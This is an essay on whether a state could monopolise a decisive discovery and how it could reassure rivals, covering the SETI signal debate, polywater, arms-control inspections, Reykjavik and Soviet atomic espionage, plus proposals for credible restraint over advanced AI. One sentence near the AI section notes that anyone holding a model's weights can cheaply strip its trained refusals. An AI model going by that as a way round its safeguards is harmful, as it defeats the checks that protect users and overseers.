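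The two sides have argued most about the sixth condition. Large radio telescopes cost so much because they are general instruments that can point almost anywhere and cover a huge range of frequencies. Once somebody has found a signal, a listener needs only a narrow-band receiver and a dish that can follow one spot in the sky. Wright and colleagues put the cost at tens of thousands to millions of dollars, depending on the signal. Many dishes now used to communicate with satellites would do, singly or combined, and outsiders could not tell this use from ordinary satellite work. Wright and colleagues add that the paper Wisian and Traphagan cited as evidence that there are few suitable facilities doesn't support the claim. In that paper, John Gertz wrote that hiding a signal's position would be difficult, at least among Western democracies, because many telescopes would help confirm the signal.

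Axe (2022), in *Will First Contact With ET Spark a War Among Humans?*, reported Wisian's answer that a faint signal would still need something like a major radio telescope, and that countries have few of these and cannot build them quickly. Neither side has published an estimate of how faint the signal would have to be, but a rough calculation suggests that China's FAST, the largest single dish, would hardly give China a monopoly on a steady beacon. FAST is 500 metres across and uses about 300 metres at a time, which gives it nine times the collecting area of a 100-metre telescope. Sensitivity to a steady tone normally grows with the area and with the square root of the listening time, so the smaller telescope would need to listen 81 times as long. It would take just under seven hours to detect a tone that FAST detects in five minutes.

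A small dish can detect a faint message by adding up hours of listening, but only if the message repeats. A changing message requires more collecting area, and about 900 10-metre dishes would match FAST. A rich country could assemble those, but not in a week. Wisian is right that a faint message, sent once, could give one country a temporary monopoly.

### Eight years for an answer

The nearest star is about four light-years away, so a reply to a message would take at least eight years to arrive. Most stars that astronomers search are at least 200 light-years away, so a reply would take 400 years or more. The American atomic monopoly, by comparison, lasted four years. Rivals would have time to build any receivers they lacked before the state that first detected the signal received its first reply.

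Wright has since accepted an exception. Cooper and Donlin (2022), in *Would Global Conflict Follow First Contact?*, report his view that a monopoly would be possible only with a one-way "encyclopedia galactica", a broadcast that contains everything its senders want to tell us. Nobody has to reply to such a message, so the delay in exchanging messages would not prevent a monopoly. Wright thinks there is no reason to expect such a broadcast.

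A state that had the encyclopedia would still need to be able to use it. Wright and colleagues imagine medieval scholars with a good translation of a textbook on nuclear weapons. The book would have been useless to them because they lacked the nuclear physics and engineering to apply it. A modern state could exploit an alien insight quickly only if human science were already close to it, in which case other countries would also be close and would soon catch up.

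This argument is persuasive about the long run. But the Soviet Union was close behind in 1945, and the American monopoly still lasted long enough to frighten Stalin. Wright and colleagues also admit there could be borderline cases, such as fusion power or advanced AI, where our own knowledge is advanced enough for a hint to give a state a lasting lead. They expect states to cooperate in such cases, as with ITER, the international fusion project.

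They also argue that nuclear deterrence would survive an alien weapon, since its owner could still suffer nuclear retaliation. That holds for a bigger bomb, but it would not hold for knowledge that let one side find the other's missile submarines, as Team B feared. An excluded state could not rule out such knowledge without seeing the message.

Wright and colleagues object on political grounds that states want other things besides power. A government that hid the first evidence of alien life would give up enormous prestige, and they note that China, the country they think most able to behave as Wisian and Traphagan fear, cares a great deal about prestige. But a state could announce the detection, take the credit, and still keep what it had decoded secret.

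### Guards at the gate

The two sides disagree most sharply over security. Wright and colleagues say that locking down observatories would fail, because thousands of other dishes could do the same job and because the thing worth stealing is information. As Wright told Cooper and Donlin, "you can't guard the coordinates and frequency with guns." Worse, armed guards might convince foreigners that an observatory had found something, and so prompt the espionage the guards were meant to prevent.

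The size of this effect depends on how unusual the guards are. Suppose a foreign analyst thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that a particular observatory has found a signal. She expects guards to appear half the time if it has, and one time in 100 if it hasn't. When guards appear, she should raise the probability of a detection to about 5%, nearly fifty times what it was. But Wisian and Traphagan wanted the precautions in place before any detection. If every observatory had had guards for years, she would expect to see them whether or not there was a signal, so seeing them would not change her estimate. The objection is therefore much stronger against a country that guards its telescopes alone or suddenly than against guards introduced gradually at observatories everywhere.

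Wisian thinks critics have exaggerated what he asked for. He told Cooper and Donlin that he had in mind the routine precautions of any government building, such as active-shooter training and a plan to account for everyone inside. Wright and colleagues agree that scientists need protection, since a discovery could make them targets of harassment or attack. The two sides still disagree about how much to protect the telescopes, and the original comparison with nuclear plants suggested more than routine precautions.

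### A race that needs no signal

Both sides accept that a mistaken perception could start the race. Wright and colleagues call this the legitimate worry in the 2020 argument. A leader who has seen films about alien messages may believe that a rival has received one, even if all nine conditions fail. A government that doesn't want to dominate anyone may also act first because it fears that another government does. Wisian went further, telling Cooper and Donlin that the facts were "almost irrelevant" next to the perception that a signal could contain important information.

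Wright, Haramia and Swiney would correct the mistaken belief in a monopoly by publishing raw data immediately, exchanging scientists and teaching officials what a detection would probably look like. Other observatories would notice if one that normally publishes its data stopped. Wisian and Traphagan, however, doubt that officials would listen. Some evidence supports Wright's confidence in openness. In December 2020 the press reported a candidate signal from the direction of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, and its position and frequency came out before anyone had confirmed it. It turned out to be interference from Earth. In 2022 a similar claim from FAST, based on work that included Berkeley astronomers, also collapsed quickly.

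These examples involve civilian astronomers who already shared their data. Michael Michaud, a former American diplomat who helped draft the first rules on how to announce a detection, raised a harder case with Cooper and Donlin. A military or intelligence agency might pick up a signal by accident and keep quiet, either because it did not know what to do or to avoid revealing how well it could listen. Open observatories would not prevent that. Michaud also expected that if Russia or China detected a signal first, they might withhold it until they had extracted what was most useful.

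Wisian and Traphagan don't seem to have published a formal reply to the 2022 article, but they have kept responding in the press. They acknowledged to Cooper and Donlin that working out which signals are faint enough to monopolise could be a next step. Wisian also stressed that the scenario is possible but not likely. Traphagan has sounded more alarmed. In *We Need a Diplomatic Game Plan for When We Meet E.T* (Axe, 2023), he said the most likely bad outcome was a nuclear or biological war growing out of a race to profit from contact. Both camps want information shared, but in the same article Wisian doubted that states would agree to a treaty on sharing it.

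### What the search community has promised

Scientists have had rules for handling a detection of extraterrestrial intelligence since 1989, when the International Academy of Astronautics, a non-governmental body, adopted its *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. The academy replaced this declaration in 2010 and again in June 2026. The table compares the 1989 declaration, the 2010 text as given in the SETI Institute's *Protocols for an ETI Signal Detection*, and the 2026 *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*.

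| | 1989 | 2010 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before confirmation | Tell the other parties to the declaration and one's own national authorities, but not the public | Check with other investigators; no duty to disclose, and no premature disclosure | Check with other organisations, ideally using different instruments and methods; no duty to disclose |
| After confirmation | Tell astronomers everywhere, the UN Secretary-General and the public, and release the data | Report fully to the same audiences, including any content of the signal | Report fully, with peer review, and keep the data in at least two places |
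| Reply | None before international consultations | None without first seeking the consent of a body such as the UN | None before consultations through the UN and similar bodies |

None of these texts binds a government. Garrett, Denning and colleagues, who led the latest revision, report in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025) that they chose to treat it as the field's shared best practice rather than ask organisations to sign it. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) announced that more than 350 researchers and practitioners were involved in the update. Garrett and colleagues report that they sent the August 2025 draft to over 350 people and got 30 responses.

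All three texts allow a period in which the discoverers and their helpers know about a candidate and the public doesn't. This makes scientific sense because most candidates turn out to be interference, but it is also when a foreign government would most want information. The 1989 version had the discoverer inform its own national authorities during that period, which would have given one government a head start. The later versions dropped this instruction. The 2026 version adds that scientists may need to talk about a candidate early to dispel rumours.

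### The polywater gap

In the early 1960s Nikolai Fedyakin, working at a technological institute in Kostroma, northeast of Moscow, found that water condensing inside very thin glass tubes behaved strangely (Distillations, *The Rise and Fall of Polywater*, 2020). Boris Deryagin's group at the Institute of Physical Chemistry in Moscow took over the work and reported a liquid that was denser than ordinary water, melted at a lower temperature and hardly evaporated. Others later called it polywater, on the theory that its molecules had linked into long chains or networks.

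Deryagin openly described polywater at a scientific meeting in the United States in 1967, but hardly anyone was interested. The Skeptic's *Nothing but a Dirty Film?* traces how this changed. In 1968 Brian Pethica announced that his group had verified the Soviet work. The same year the US Office of Naval Research noticed polywater in its regular summaries of European research, and in February 1969 it held a conference on the subject for American scientists only.

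Robert Stromberg, a chemist at the National Bureau of Standards, made the substance himself. According to an article by his great-nephew in Slate (2013), he followed the Soviet procedure faithfully. He drew fresh, very thin glass tubes to avoid contamination, condensed water in them, left them for about 18 hours and collected the tiny bubbles with a syringe. The liquid had the odd density, viscosity and melting point that Deryagin had reported. In 1969 Stromberg and his colleagues confirmed the discovery.

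The American government now feared a research gap, and PBS's *Polywater* records that the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency took an interest. That year the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the country had "apparently closed the polywater gap" and that the Pentagon was paying to get ahead of the Soviet Union. Atlas Obscura's *Polywater, the Soviet Scientific Secret That Made the World Gulp*, which quotes the report, notes that Stromberg and many other scientists thought the scare illogical. In 1970 the *New York Times* reported that Soviet scientists had made polywater a few months after the Americans, although its earlier articles had correctly reported that the Soviets made it first.

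The Soviet Union never had a monopoly on polywater. The recipe was so simple that in June 1973 an American magazine explained how to make polywater at home. The Soviets were ahead only in having tried it first, and the Americans held the conference that excluded foreigners.

### Why copying the experiment was not enough

Polywater was ordinary water containing impurities. In 1971 Denis Rousseau, a chemist at Bell Laboratories, showed that his own sweat had an infrared spectrum very like polywater's. Deryagin's group then examined its samples with an electron probe, which identifies the elements in a tiny specimen, and found silicon or other impurities in even the cleanest. Silicon is a main ingredient of glass, so the tubes were an obvious possible source. In 1973 Physics Today reported that Deryagin had come to agree with his opponents.

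The polywater scare lasted about as long as the missile gap, and far less long than the belief in a beam weapon:

| False belief | When American alarm began | When decisive evidence came | What settled it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The missile gap | 1957 | 1961 | Satellite photographs |
| Polywater | 1968 | 1971 to 1973 | Laboratories analysed their own samples |
| A beam weapon at Semipalatinsk | 1977 | 1992 | Americans visited the site |

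Three cases can't prove much, and polywater was unusually easy to check because a chemist could make it overnight for almost nothing. Still, the comparison with Semipalatinsk suggests that such scares end sooner when outsiders can check the claim. Both began when Americans misread the results of a Soviet project. The polywater scare ended in about five years because sceptics could make and test the substance, while the beam-weapon theory could survive for fifteen because only Soviet scientists could enter the building.

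Open replication also spread the error before it corrected it. Almost nobody in the United States cared about polywater until Pethica and then Stromberg repeated the experiment. They got the same result because they used the same kind of tubes, and a tenth laboratory using the same method would have added almost no evidence. Chemists made progress when they moved from trying to produce the liquid to analysing what it was made of. The 2026 declaration on extraterrestrial signals reflects this experience better than the earlier versions do. The 1989 text called for observations at other sites and the 2010 text for a second facility or organisation, while the new one also calls for different instruments and methods.

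How quickly a false belief about an alien signal would end depends on how many telescopes could receive it, a point on which Wisian and Wright disagree. If hundreds of dishes could pick it up, a claim that one country had a private channel would probably collapse in weeks. If only one telescope could, outsiders would be in the same position as they were with Semipalatinsk. Even sharing the recording would not settle what anyone had learned from it. The Space Review's *Stranger danger* predicts that failure to decipher a message would lead people to suspect officials of concealing information they did not have. The polywater case offers little help with that suspicion, because chemists refuted polywater by finding silicon in the samples, whereas a government that had decoded nothing would have no comparable evidence to show.

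## Why the holder's assurances are not believed

It is as hard for a government to prove that it means no harm by a discovery as to prove that it has decoded nothing from an alien message. Foreigners can see what it says and some of what it builds, but not what it intends, and a hostile government would say and build much the same things.

A holder that planned to dominate its neighbours would want them to stay calm until it was ready, so it would give the same assurances as a peaceful one. Political scientists call such statements "cheap talk", because a state gives up nothing by making them. Buildings and budgets are only a little more informative, since almost every technology has both civil and military uses (Vaynman and Volpe 2023, *Dual Use Deception*). For example, a reactor that makes electricity also makes plutonium, which can be used in weapons.

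Even proof that the present government was peaceful would not be enough to reassure other states because, as Jervis points out, that government cannot bind its successors. If each change of government has a one-in-ten chance of bringing in a hostile one, the chance that at least one of the next five will be hostile is about 41%.

### When a costly signal works

A costly signal is an action that gives others a reason to believe a state's claim because it requires a sacrifice. It shows that a holder is peaceful only if a hostile holder would refuse to make the same sacrifice.

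Suppose that if other states don't believe the holder, they will start rival programmes, and it will lose 10 units whatever its aims. The holder can invite foreign scientists to work in its laboratory. A peaceful holder would lose 4 units by doing this, mostly in trade secrets. A hostile one would lose 40, because the visitors would expose its planned weapon and ruin the plan. Only a peaceful holder would lose less by inviting the scientists than by facing rival programmes, so the others can trust a holder that sends the invitation.

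Suppose the holder is about to gain such a lead that the others would attack to prevent it, and it tries to reassure them by scrapping part of its navy. Any holder would lose 10 units in an attack, and a hostile holder would also lose the 40 it hoped to gain by using its lead. A peaceful holder will therefore give up as much as 10 to avoid an attack, and a hostile one as much as 50. If scrapping the ships means losing 9, both kinds will do it, but if it means losing 11, only the hostile one will. A hostile holder would accept any loss that a peaceful one would.

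Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, prove this for a model of two states competing over AI, adapted from older work on how states show they are willing to fight. In those older models, spending can be informative because a state that cares little about a dispute gains less by bluffing, but in the AI model the state with the worst aims gains the most.

A holder can also arrange to suffer a penalty only if it breaks its word, which political scientists call tying its hands. If the penalty is 30, a hostile holder will promise restraint and later break the promise for a net gain of 10. If the penalty is 45, it will make the promise and keep it. In both cases hostile and benign holders make the same promise, so outsiders can't tell from it which kind they face. With the larger penalty this doesn't matter, because both kinds keep the promise. Patell and Guest find one exception,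 which is that a hostile holder might refuse to promise at all if it would rather fight now than leave its lead unused, for instance because it feared that a rival would soon catch up.

### Why the holder cannot simply let inspectors in

The invitation to foreign scientists worked because a peaceful holder had little to lose by making it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that in practice such openness is often dangerous. They ask why states spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016 when agreed limits could have left rivals equally secure for less. Their answer is a transparency-security tradeoff, in which inspectors who can look everywhere also learn how to attack the state or overthrow its government. The usual explanation is that each side fears secret cheating, but a state could remove that fear by allowing such inspections.

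In their model one state might arm in secret, and the other watches it and ends the deal if it catches any cheating. In each period cheating costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*, in which case the cheat ends up better off by *G* than if it had been caught and punished. If the attempt fails, the other side detects it with probability *τ*. Let *S* be the total saving from the deal, which is also the most that the watching side could offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out the small discount for future periods, cheating does not pay as long as

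[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

With illustrative values of *λ* = 0.2, *G* = 60, *S* = 20 and *k* = 2, the watching side must detect at least 37.5% of failed attempts. If the weapon is more valuable and *G* rises to 80, the minimum rises to 62.5%. This minimum is the transparency requirement. Spies and satellites may meet it without the watched state's help, in which case the two sides can make a deal without inspections.

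If spies and satellites are not good enough, the state that might arm has to admit inspectors, but there is a limit to what it can safely show them. Above that limit, the inspecting side learns so much that it would do better to attack, or to build weapons against the weaknesses it has found, than to keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this the security requirement. Suppose the inspecting side would expect cheating at any level of inspection below 37.5%, and the most the host can safely allow is 60%. The two sides can then agree on any level in between. But if the laboratory is inside an air base, and inspectors would see the base's defences on the way in, the maximum might fall to 30%. No level would then satisfy both sides. At 35%, the inspecting side would still expect cheating and the host would already have reason to fear attack.

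The minimum inspection needed to detect cheating goes up when a weapon would be decisive, quick to make, small, or hard to tell from civilian work. The maximum the holder can safely allow goes down when the activity shares its buildings and staff with other secrets. Most of these conditions are likely to apply to a new discovery in one government's laboratory. The holder also has to worry that inspectors will copy the discovery, as well as that they will help someone to bomb it. Coe and Vaynman's model, which is about military weakness, does not directly treat the danger of copying. American critics of international control raised this danger in 1946 over the Baruch Plan.

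Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. The office that had hidden those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work, so inspectors needed access to the people and places that kept him alive. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. On tapes that American forces later captured, Iraqi officials discussed the danger that inspections posed to him, and they mostly obstructed visits to these sites. High-level American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened if Iraq could have proved its programmes were suspended without endangering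 Saddam. That is probably too confident, because the United States was already trying to overthrow him and might not have been satisfied by a clean report.

A state may also refuse inspectors because it is weaker than others think. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspection of its forces partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks had fallen. France might then have doubted that Britain could keep its promise to defend France. The same governments still agreed to limit large warships, which foreign spies could watch being built.

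States can sometimes make the tradeoff less severe. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a ban on medium-range missiles. American officials eventually decided that they could not accept such inspections themselves, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and radar. In the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, they proposed a sensor at the exit of a single missile factory, which would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of the others. Soviet political leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals' secrecy mostly concealed waste and incompetence, and the two sides signed a treaty. Vaynman argues in a later book that changes of leadership can make such agreements possible, because states that used to expect deception become willing to take a calculated risk on a heavily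 inspected deal.

Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races they studied, in which they found the tradeoff, account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. This figure does not measure how much of that spending easier inspection would have saved.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a missile defence programme that he presented as protection for everyone. The shield looked to Soviet leaders like preparation for an attack, because a state that had one could strike first and then stop the victim's remaining missiles.

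Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986 and came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006), a collection of documents from both governments, reports that American officials had expected no agreement. By the last afternoon the two leaders had accepted a 50% cut in long-range nuclear weapons within five years and the elimination of at least ballistic missiles by the end of 1996. Both countries would stay in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences, for ten years. The leaders could not agree on where the United States might test SDI during those ten years. Gorbachev wanted all testing kept inside the laboratory.

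Reagan said that after ten years either side could build defences if it chose, and he offered to share the American system. The U.S. State Department's memorandum of the final session, *Cold War* (1986), quotes him as saying, "We will make it available to the Soviet side if it wants it." Savranskaya and Blanton consider the offer apparently sincere. Gorbachev dismissed it, saying that the United States would not even share milking machines. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan's Parting Shot*, repeating a *New York Times* account from just after the summit, quotes him as telling Reagan, "I don't believe you're going to share it."

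Gorbachev's point about milking machines was a good one, because a government that withheld farm equipment was unlikely to hand over what might be its most valuable military technology. Reagan also gave up nothing by making the offer. If the United States deployed at the end of the ten years, somebody else would be president, and the American armed forces would probably have fought the transfer. Reagan himself raised this problem while trying to be reassuring. In the Soviet record, the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*, he says that the leaders of that time might find the system too expensive and give it up. But they might equally decide to deploy it and keep it to themselves.

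In the same conversation, Gorbachev also pointed out that the two sides interpreted the 1972 treaty differently, and he expected a loose reading to let the Americans test wherever they liked while claiming to comply. By the end of the ten years, the United States would be ready to deploy a shield and the Soviet Union would have destroyed its missiles. If he accepted that, he said, Moscow would call him "a fool and irresponsible leader". Reagan's explanation that SDI was like a gas mask, kept in case a madman built new missiles, did not convince him. He had heard it "probably ten times already". According to Making the History of 1989, an online collection of documents, some Soviet officials also worried that tests in space could lead to weapons that attacked from space.

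Reagan seems to have been baffled by the suspicion. He told Gorbachev that he did not understand how anyone could think he wanted a military advantage, and he complained that the Soviet Union was violating the treaty with a radar at Krasnoyarsk. He could not offer the restriction that would have reassured Gorbachev, because he had publicly promised Americans he would not give up SDI and his critics would say he had surrendered. Patell and Guest discuss public promises as a way of making restraint believable, but Reagan's promise made restraint harder.

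The two leaders' advisers had already disagreed over this in all-night talks after the first day of the summit. The Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov told the American side that its proposal required "an exceptional level of trust" and that his side could not accept it. Savranskaya and Blanton suggest that Gorbachev could have accepted the offer to share anyway and left the Americans to honour it. The Americans would then at least have been embarrassed to break their promise. But the Soviet Union would have been giving up missiles for all of those ten years before it found out whether the Americans would keep it.

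Soviet alarm about SDI had limits. Gorbachev's scientists had told him that the defences probably would not work, and that multiple warheads and decoys could defeat them easily and cheaply if they did. The Nation's *How We Ended the Cold War* says that Soviet leaders thought deployment improbable and planned to answer it with more missiles or cheap countermeasures, not a shield of their own. Podvig (2017), in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, finds from official Soviet documents that Moscow was seriously concerned about SDI but that the programme did not decisively advance arms control. Opinion was divided among the military, the defence industry and the political leadership, and Podvig (2013) concluded that on balance SDI "seriously complicated" the negotiations.

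If SDI was so easy to defeat, it is not obvious why Gorbachev gave up an agreement over it. One possible reason is that the cheap countermeasures were more missiles, carrying more warheads and decoys, and the agreement would have abolished the missiles. A shield useless against thousands of warheads might have worked against the few a cheating or desperate state had hidden. Gorbachev may also have decided he had asked for too much. On 30 October he and the Politburo discussed allowing tests in the air and on the ground, though still not in space. By then the Iran-Contra scandal was about to weaken Reagan, and the two sides never returned to the bargain.

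### What the United States could do about AI

Patell and Guest, who work at two AI policy institutes, ask how the United States could reassure its rivals if it seemed likely to develop AI far more powerful than theirs. It would have to convince them that it would not threaten their survival even if it easily could. At the extreme, rivals fear that AI would give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one state to dominate all others. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible, but they think rivals might fear it enough to attack first. Washington could not reassure them just by saying that the AI belongs to private companies. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated its ability as an extension of American state power.

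They sort costly signals into four kinds, by when the state pays:

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Use to a state about to gain overwhelming power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | None alone, since a hostile state would pay too |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | None alone, for the same reason |
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its promise | Enough if the penalty exceeds the gain, but damage to reputation is probably too small |
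| Reducible | At once, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Among the more promising, if the sum is large enough |

Most of the measures the United States could begin soon are modest. Its diplomats could keep repeating the same assurances, which would at least give rivals a chance to notice if the tone changed. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of caution, and Congress could demand more say over first strikes and secret weapons programmes. Patell and Guest think none of these would be enough alone, but several together might be.

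They also sketch three more speculative mechanisms that might make a promise of restraint more credible. The first is escrow, a form of reducible cost in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States would lose if it broke its promise. They suggest that the United States could house many AI chips in a country where it has little control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone. The second is the active shield, a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would not have to estimate what the United States would lose by striking first, because a first strike with that weapon would be impossible. A simpler version would disable a missile if it entered a particular country's airspace. The third is automatic degradation, in which credible evidence of an American first strike would trigger the locking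 or destruction of important American assets, for instance by cutting off power to military data centres.

All of these ideas have serious problems. Rivals would have to check that active shields made up most of the American arsenal and that nobody could trick the shields into firing, and these inspections would run into the tradeoff that Coe and Vaynman describe. An enemy might forge evidence of a first strike to set off automatic degradation, and the United States might build new weapons that the degradation system did not cover. An escrow large enough to matter would be hard to get through Congress, and it might not stay large enough. If AI made the American economy ten times bigger, a deposit worth 2% of today's output would equal 0.2% of the new total.

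Precautions can also cause alarm. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for secret AI weapons might convince rivals that such weapons were close. Foreign analysts who saw guards suddenly appear at an observatory would draw a similar conclusion about a discovery there.

### Why partial reassurance may be enough

In Patell and Guest's model, an excluded state does not need to be certain that it is safe. It should hold back from attacking as long as the chance that the holder will subjugate it is no more than its loss from attacking divided by its loss from being subjugated. If it would lose 10 units by attacking and 100 by being subjugated, it can tolerate a 10% chance of subjugation. If attacking might start a nuclear war and the loss rises to 60, it can tolerate a 60% chance.

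The rival also has to consider that the threat may never appear. It might think there is a 50% chance that AI can give anyone such an advantage, a 60% chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it against others. The combined risk would be 15%, which is above the 10% the rival can tolerate. To bring the risk down to 10%, measures of restraint would need to lower only the last figure, from 50% to 33%. If the rival were certain of the first two conditions, the measures would have to lower that figure to 10%.

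This depends on the rival multiplying the probability that the advantage is possible by the probability that the Americans will get it. A defence ministry that plans for the worst will assume both, and then the harder target applies.

### Whether restraint can be reversed

The obvious objection to a promise is that the government that made it, or a successor, can undo it. Patell and Guest take this seriously, because present behaviour may be a poor guide to how a state will act once nobody can punish it, and the same officials may want more when they can have more. In the formal version of their argument, a holder that turns hostile after making its promise uses its lead. But if the penalty for breaking the promise were larger than the gain, as in the example with a penalty of 45, even a new government that disliked the promise would keep it. Changes of government are most dangerous when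 a promise relies on good intentions, or on penalties that a stronger state could ignore or recover by force.

Most of the near-term measures are vulnerable in this way. Officials leave, and presidents can rewrite policies. American law requires a president who uses force without Congress's approval to end hostilities within 60 days, but the government argued in 2011 that its air strikes in Libya did not count as hostilities. A bill introduced in 2014 would have covered combat by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week, so it might not have covered an AI-enabled first strike, which could involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

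Patell and Guest's best answer is that the lead itself may be temporary. A promise that holds for several years could be enough if rivals expect to catch up by then. It therefore matters how long a reversal would take and whether anyone would notice. Repealing a law takes months and happens in public, and retrieving chips from another country would be difficult to hide. A rule about how AI models behave is much easier to reverse in secret, because anyone with a copy of a model's internal parameters can cheaply remove its trained refusals, and a foreign government might never find out. Noticing a reversal helps a rival only if the rival can still respond.

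## How excluded states respond: spying, copying and secret programmes

A government that does not trust the holder's promises can steal the discovery, copy what it steals, or develop its own version in secret. The Soviet Union did all three in response to the American atomic monopoly. Britain also built its own bomb, even though it was an ally and had helped to build the American one, so fear of attack is not the only reason for a rival programme.

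### What Stalin knew before Hiroshima

Soviet physicists worked out without the help of spies that a bomb might be possible. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that ten kilograms of fissile material would be enough for one. They built on an article that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had published in 1940 after wondering whether he should. The German invasion that June stopped their work. The historian David Holloway, author of *Stalin and the Bomb*, describes this in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

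In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London sent Moscow the report of the MAUD committee, a group of physicists advising the British government. The committee had concluded that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb, and that Britain could have one in two or three years. Holloway names the agent as John Cairncross, whom another Nuclear Museum interview describes as secretary to the cabinet member who supervised the British atomic work. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko's 2008 book on the bomb and the origins of the Cold War, which Bischof (2010) reviews in *The Nuclear Age*, points to reports that another agent, Donald Maclean, sent the same year.

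Moscow did nothing with the MAUD report. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentii Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, suspected a trap because the information seemed too good. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a Soviet intelligence officer later wrote that Beria thought the enemy was trying to lure the Soviet Union into spending heavily on work that had no future. This was the opposite of the mistake American analysts later made over the missile gap. The difference may be due to the resources a bomb project would have required, since the Soviet Union had none to spare in 1941.

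In September 1942 Stalin signed the Soviet State Defense Committee's decree *On the Organization of Work on Uranium*, which required the Academy of Sciences to report by the following April on whether a uranium bomb was possible. The physicist Igor Kurchatov, who took charge of the research, read the MAUD report and judged that good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than his colleagues had thought. Even so, the project remained small. Holloway estimates that it employed no more than about 1,000 people in early 1945, and that May Beria and Kurchatov asked for only 400 more for Kurchatov's laboratory.

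By July Soviet agents had reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb on the 10th and expected an explosion of 5 kilotons. The test took place on the 16th, and the explosion was about four times as powerful as expected. Truman then told Stalin at the Potsdam conference that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Truman remembered Stalin saying he hoped the Americans would use it against Japan. The British foreign secretary remembered only a "thank you", and Stalin's interpreter only a nod. Three Soviet officials at Potsdam wrote in their memoirs that Stalin spoke of speeding up the Soviet project.

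But Stalin did not turn it into a crash programme until two weeks after Hiroshima, when he made the bomb the highest priority of the Soviet state. Agents had told him for nearly four years that a bomb was coming, but he had funded only a modest laboratory. Holloway has seen no document showing that Soviet intelligence knew of the plan to use the bomb on Japan, and he thinks the bombing shocked Stalin. Stalin brought forward his own attack on Japanese forces by 48 hours because he feared the war would end before he could claim the territory his allies had promised him.

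### Problem Number One

A decree issued by the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) on 20 August put a special committee of nine under Beria in charge of everything from uranium mines to the bomb. It set up a directorate to run the plants and barred outsiders from asking about the directorate's work without special permission. The decree also ordered Beria to organise foreign intelligence on the uranium industry and atomic bombs.

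Stalin told Kurchatov in January 1946 to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense. The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and destroyed much of the European part of the country, yet officials called the bomb "Problem Number One" in internal documents. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some way, including about 200,000 who mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany. In 1950 the CIA guessed that the project employed up to 460,000 people, which was probably too low.

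Stalin feared American diplomatic pressure and was not preparing for an imminent attack. Holloway finds that he expected another great war in twenty or thirty years, probably after Germany and Japan had recovered, and he could see that the United States was sending its soldiers home. For Stalin, Holloway writes, as quoted in Carnegie Quarterly, "the danger was not the atomic bomb as such, but the American monopoly". In 1946 Stalin told a British journalist that atomic bombs were for frightening people with weak nerves. His policy was to build a bomb as fast as possible and, until he had one, to make no concessions, so that the Americans got no benefit from theirs.

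This refusal to look intimidated contributed to the Berlin blockade of 1948, which helped convince Western governments that the Soviet Union was expansionist and that they needed an alliance against it. The Soviet test didn't end the insecurity. Stalin kept the test secret, and Holloway takes the misleading Soviet statements after the news came out as a sign that Stalin did not feel safe.

Holloway thinks, much as Jervis does, that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if Washington had told him about the American one earlier. He began his research believing that openness would have changed the outcome, but gave up that view. He thinks a frank statement at Potsdam might have left less bitterness. It might also have sounded like a threat, because it would have reminded Stalin of what he did not have.

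### What the spies supplied

The most valuable Soviet source was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team that joined the American project. He worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, from 1944. Soviet scientists knew that plutonium could fuel a bomb but had no samples to study. Fuchs told them that plutonium from reactors gives off neutrons as some of its atoms split spontaneously. In the simplest bomb design, which fires one piece of plutonium into another, these neutrons start the chain reaction too soon and most of the material fails to explode. The Americans had solved this by implosion, which uses ordinary explosives to crush the plutonium from all sides at once. Fuchs gave the Soviets a sketch of the American bomb showing its components and important dimensions.

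In June 1946 a resolution of the USSR Council of Ministers, *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons*, called for two bombs, one modelled on the American plutonium bomb and the other on the Hiroshima bomb. Khariton, by then the chief designer, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy the plutonium design because they were under pressure to work quickly. Their bomb copied the American design, though probably not every part.

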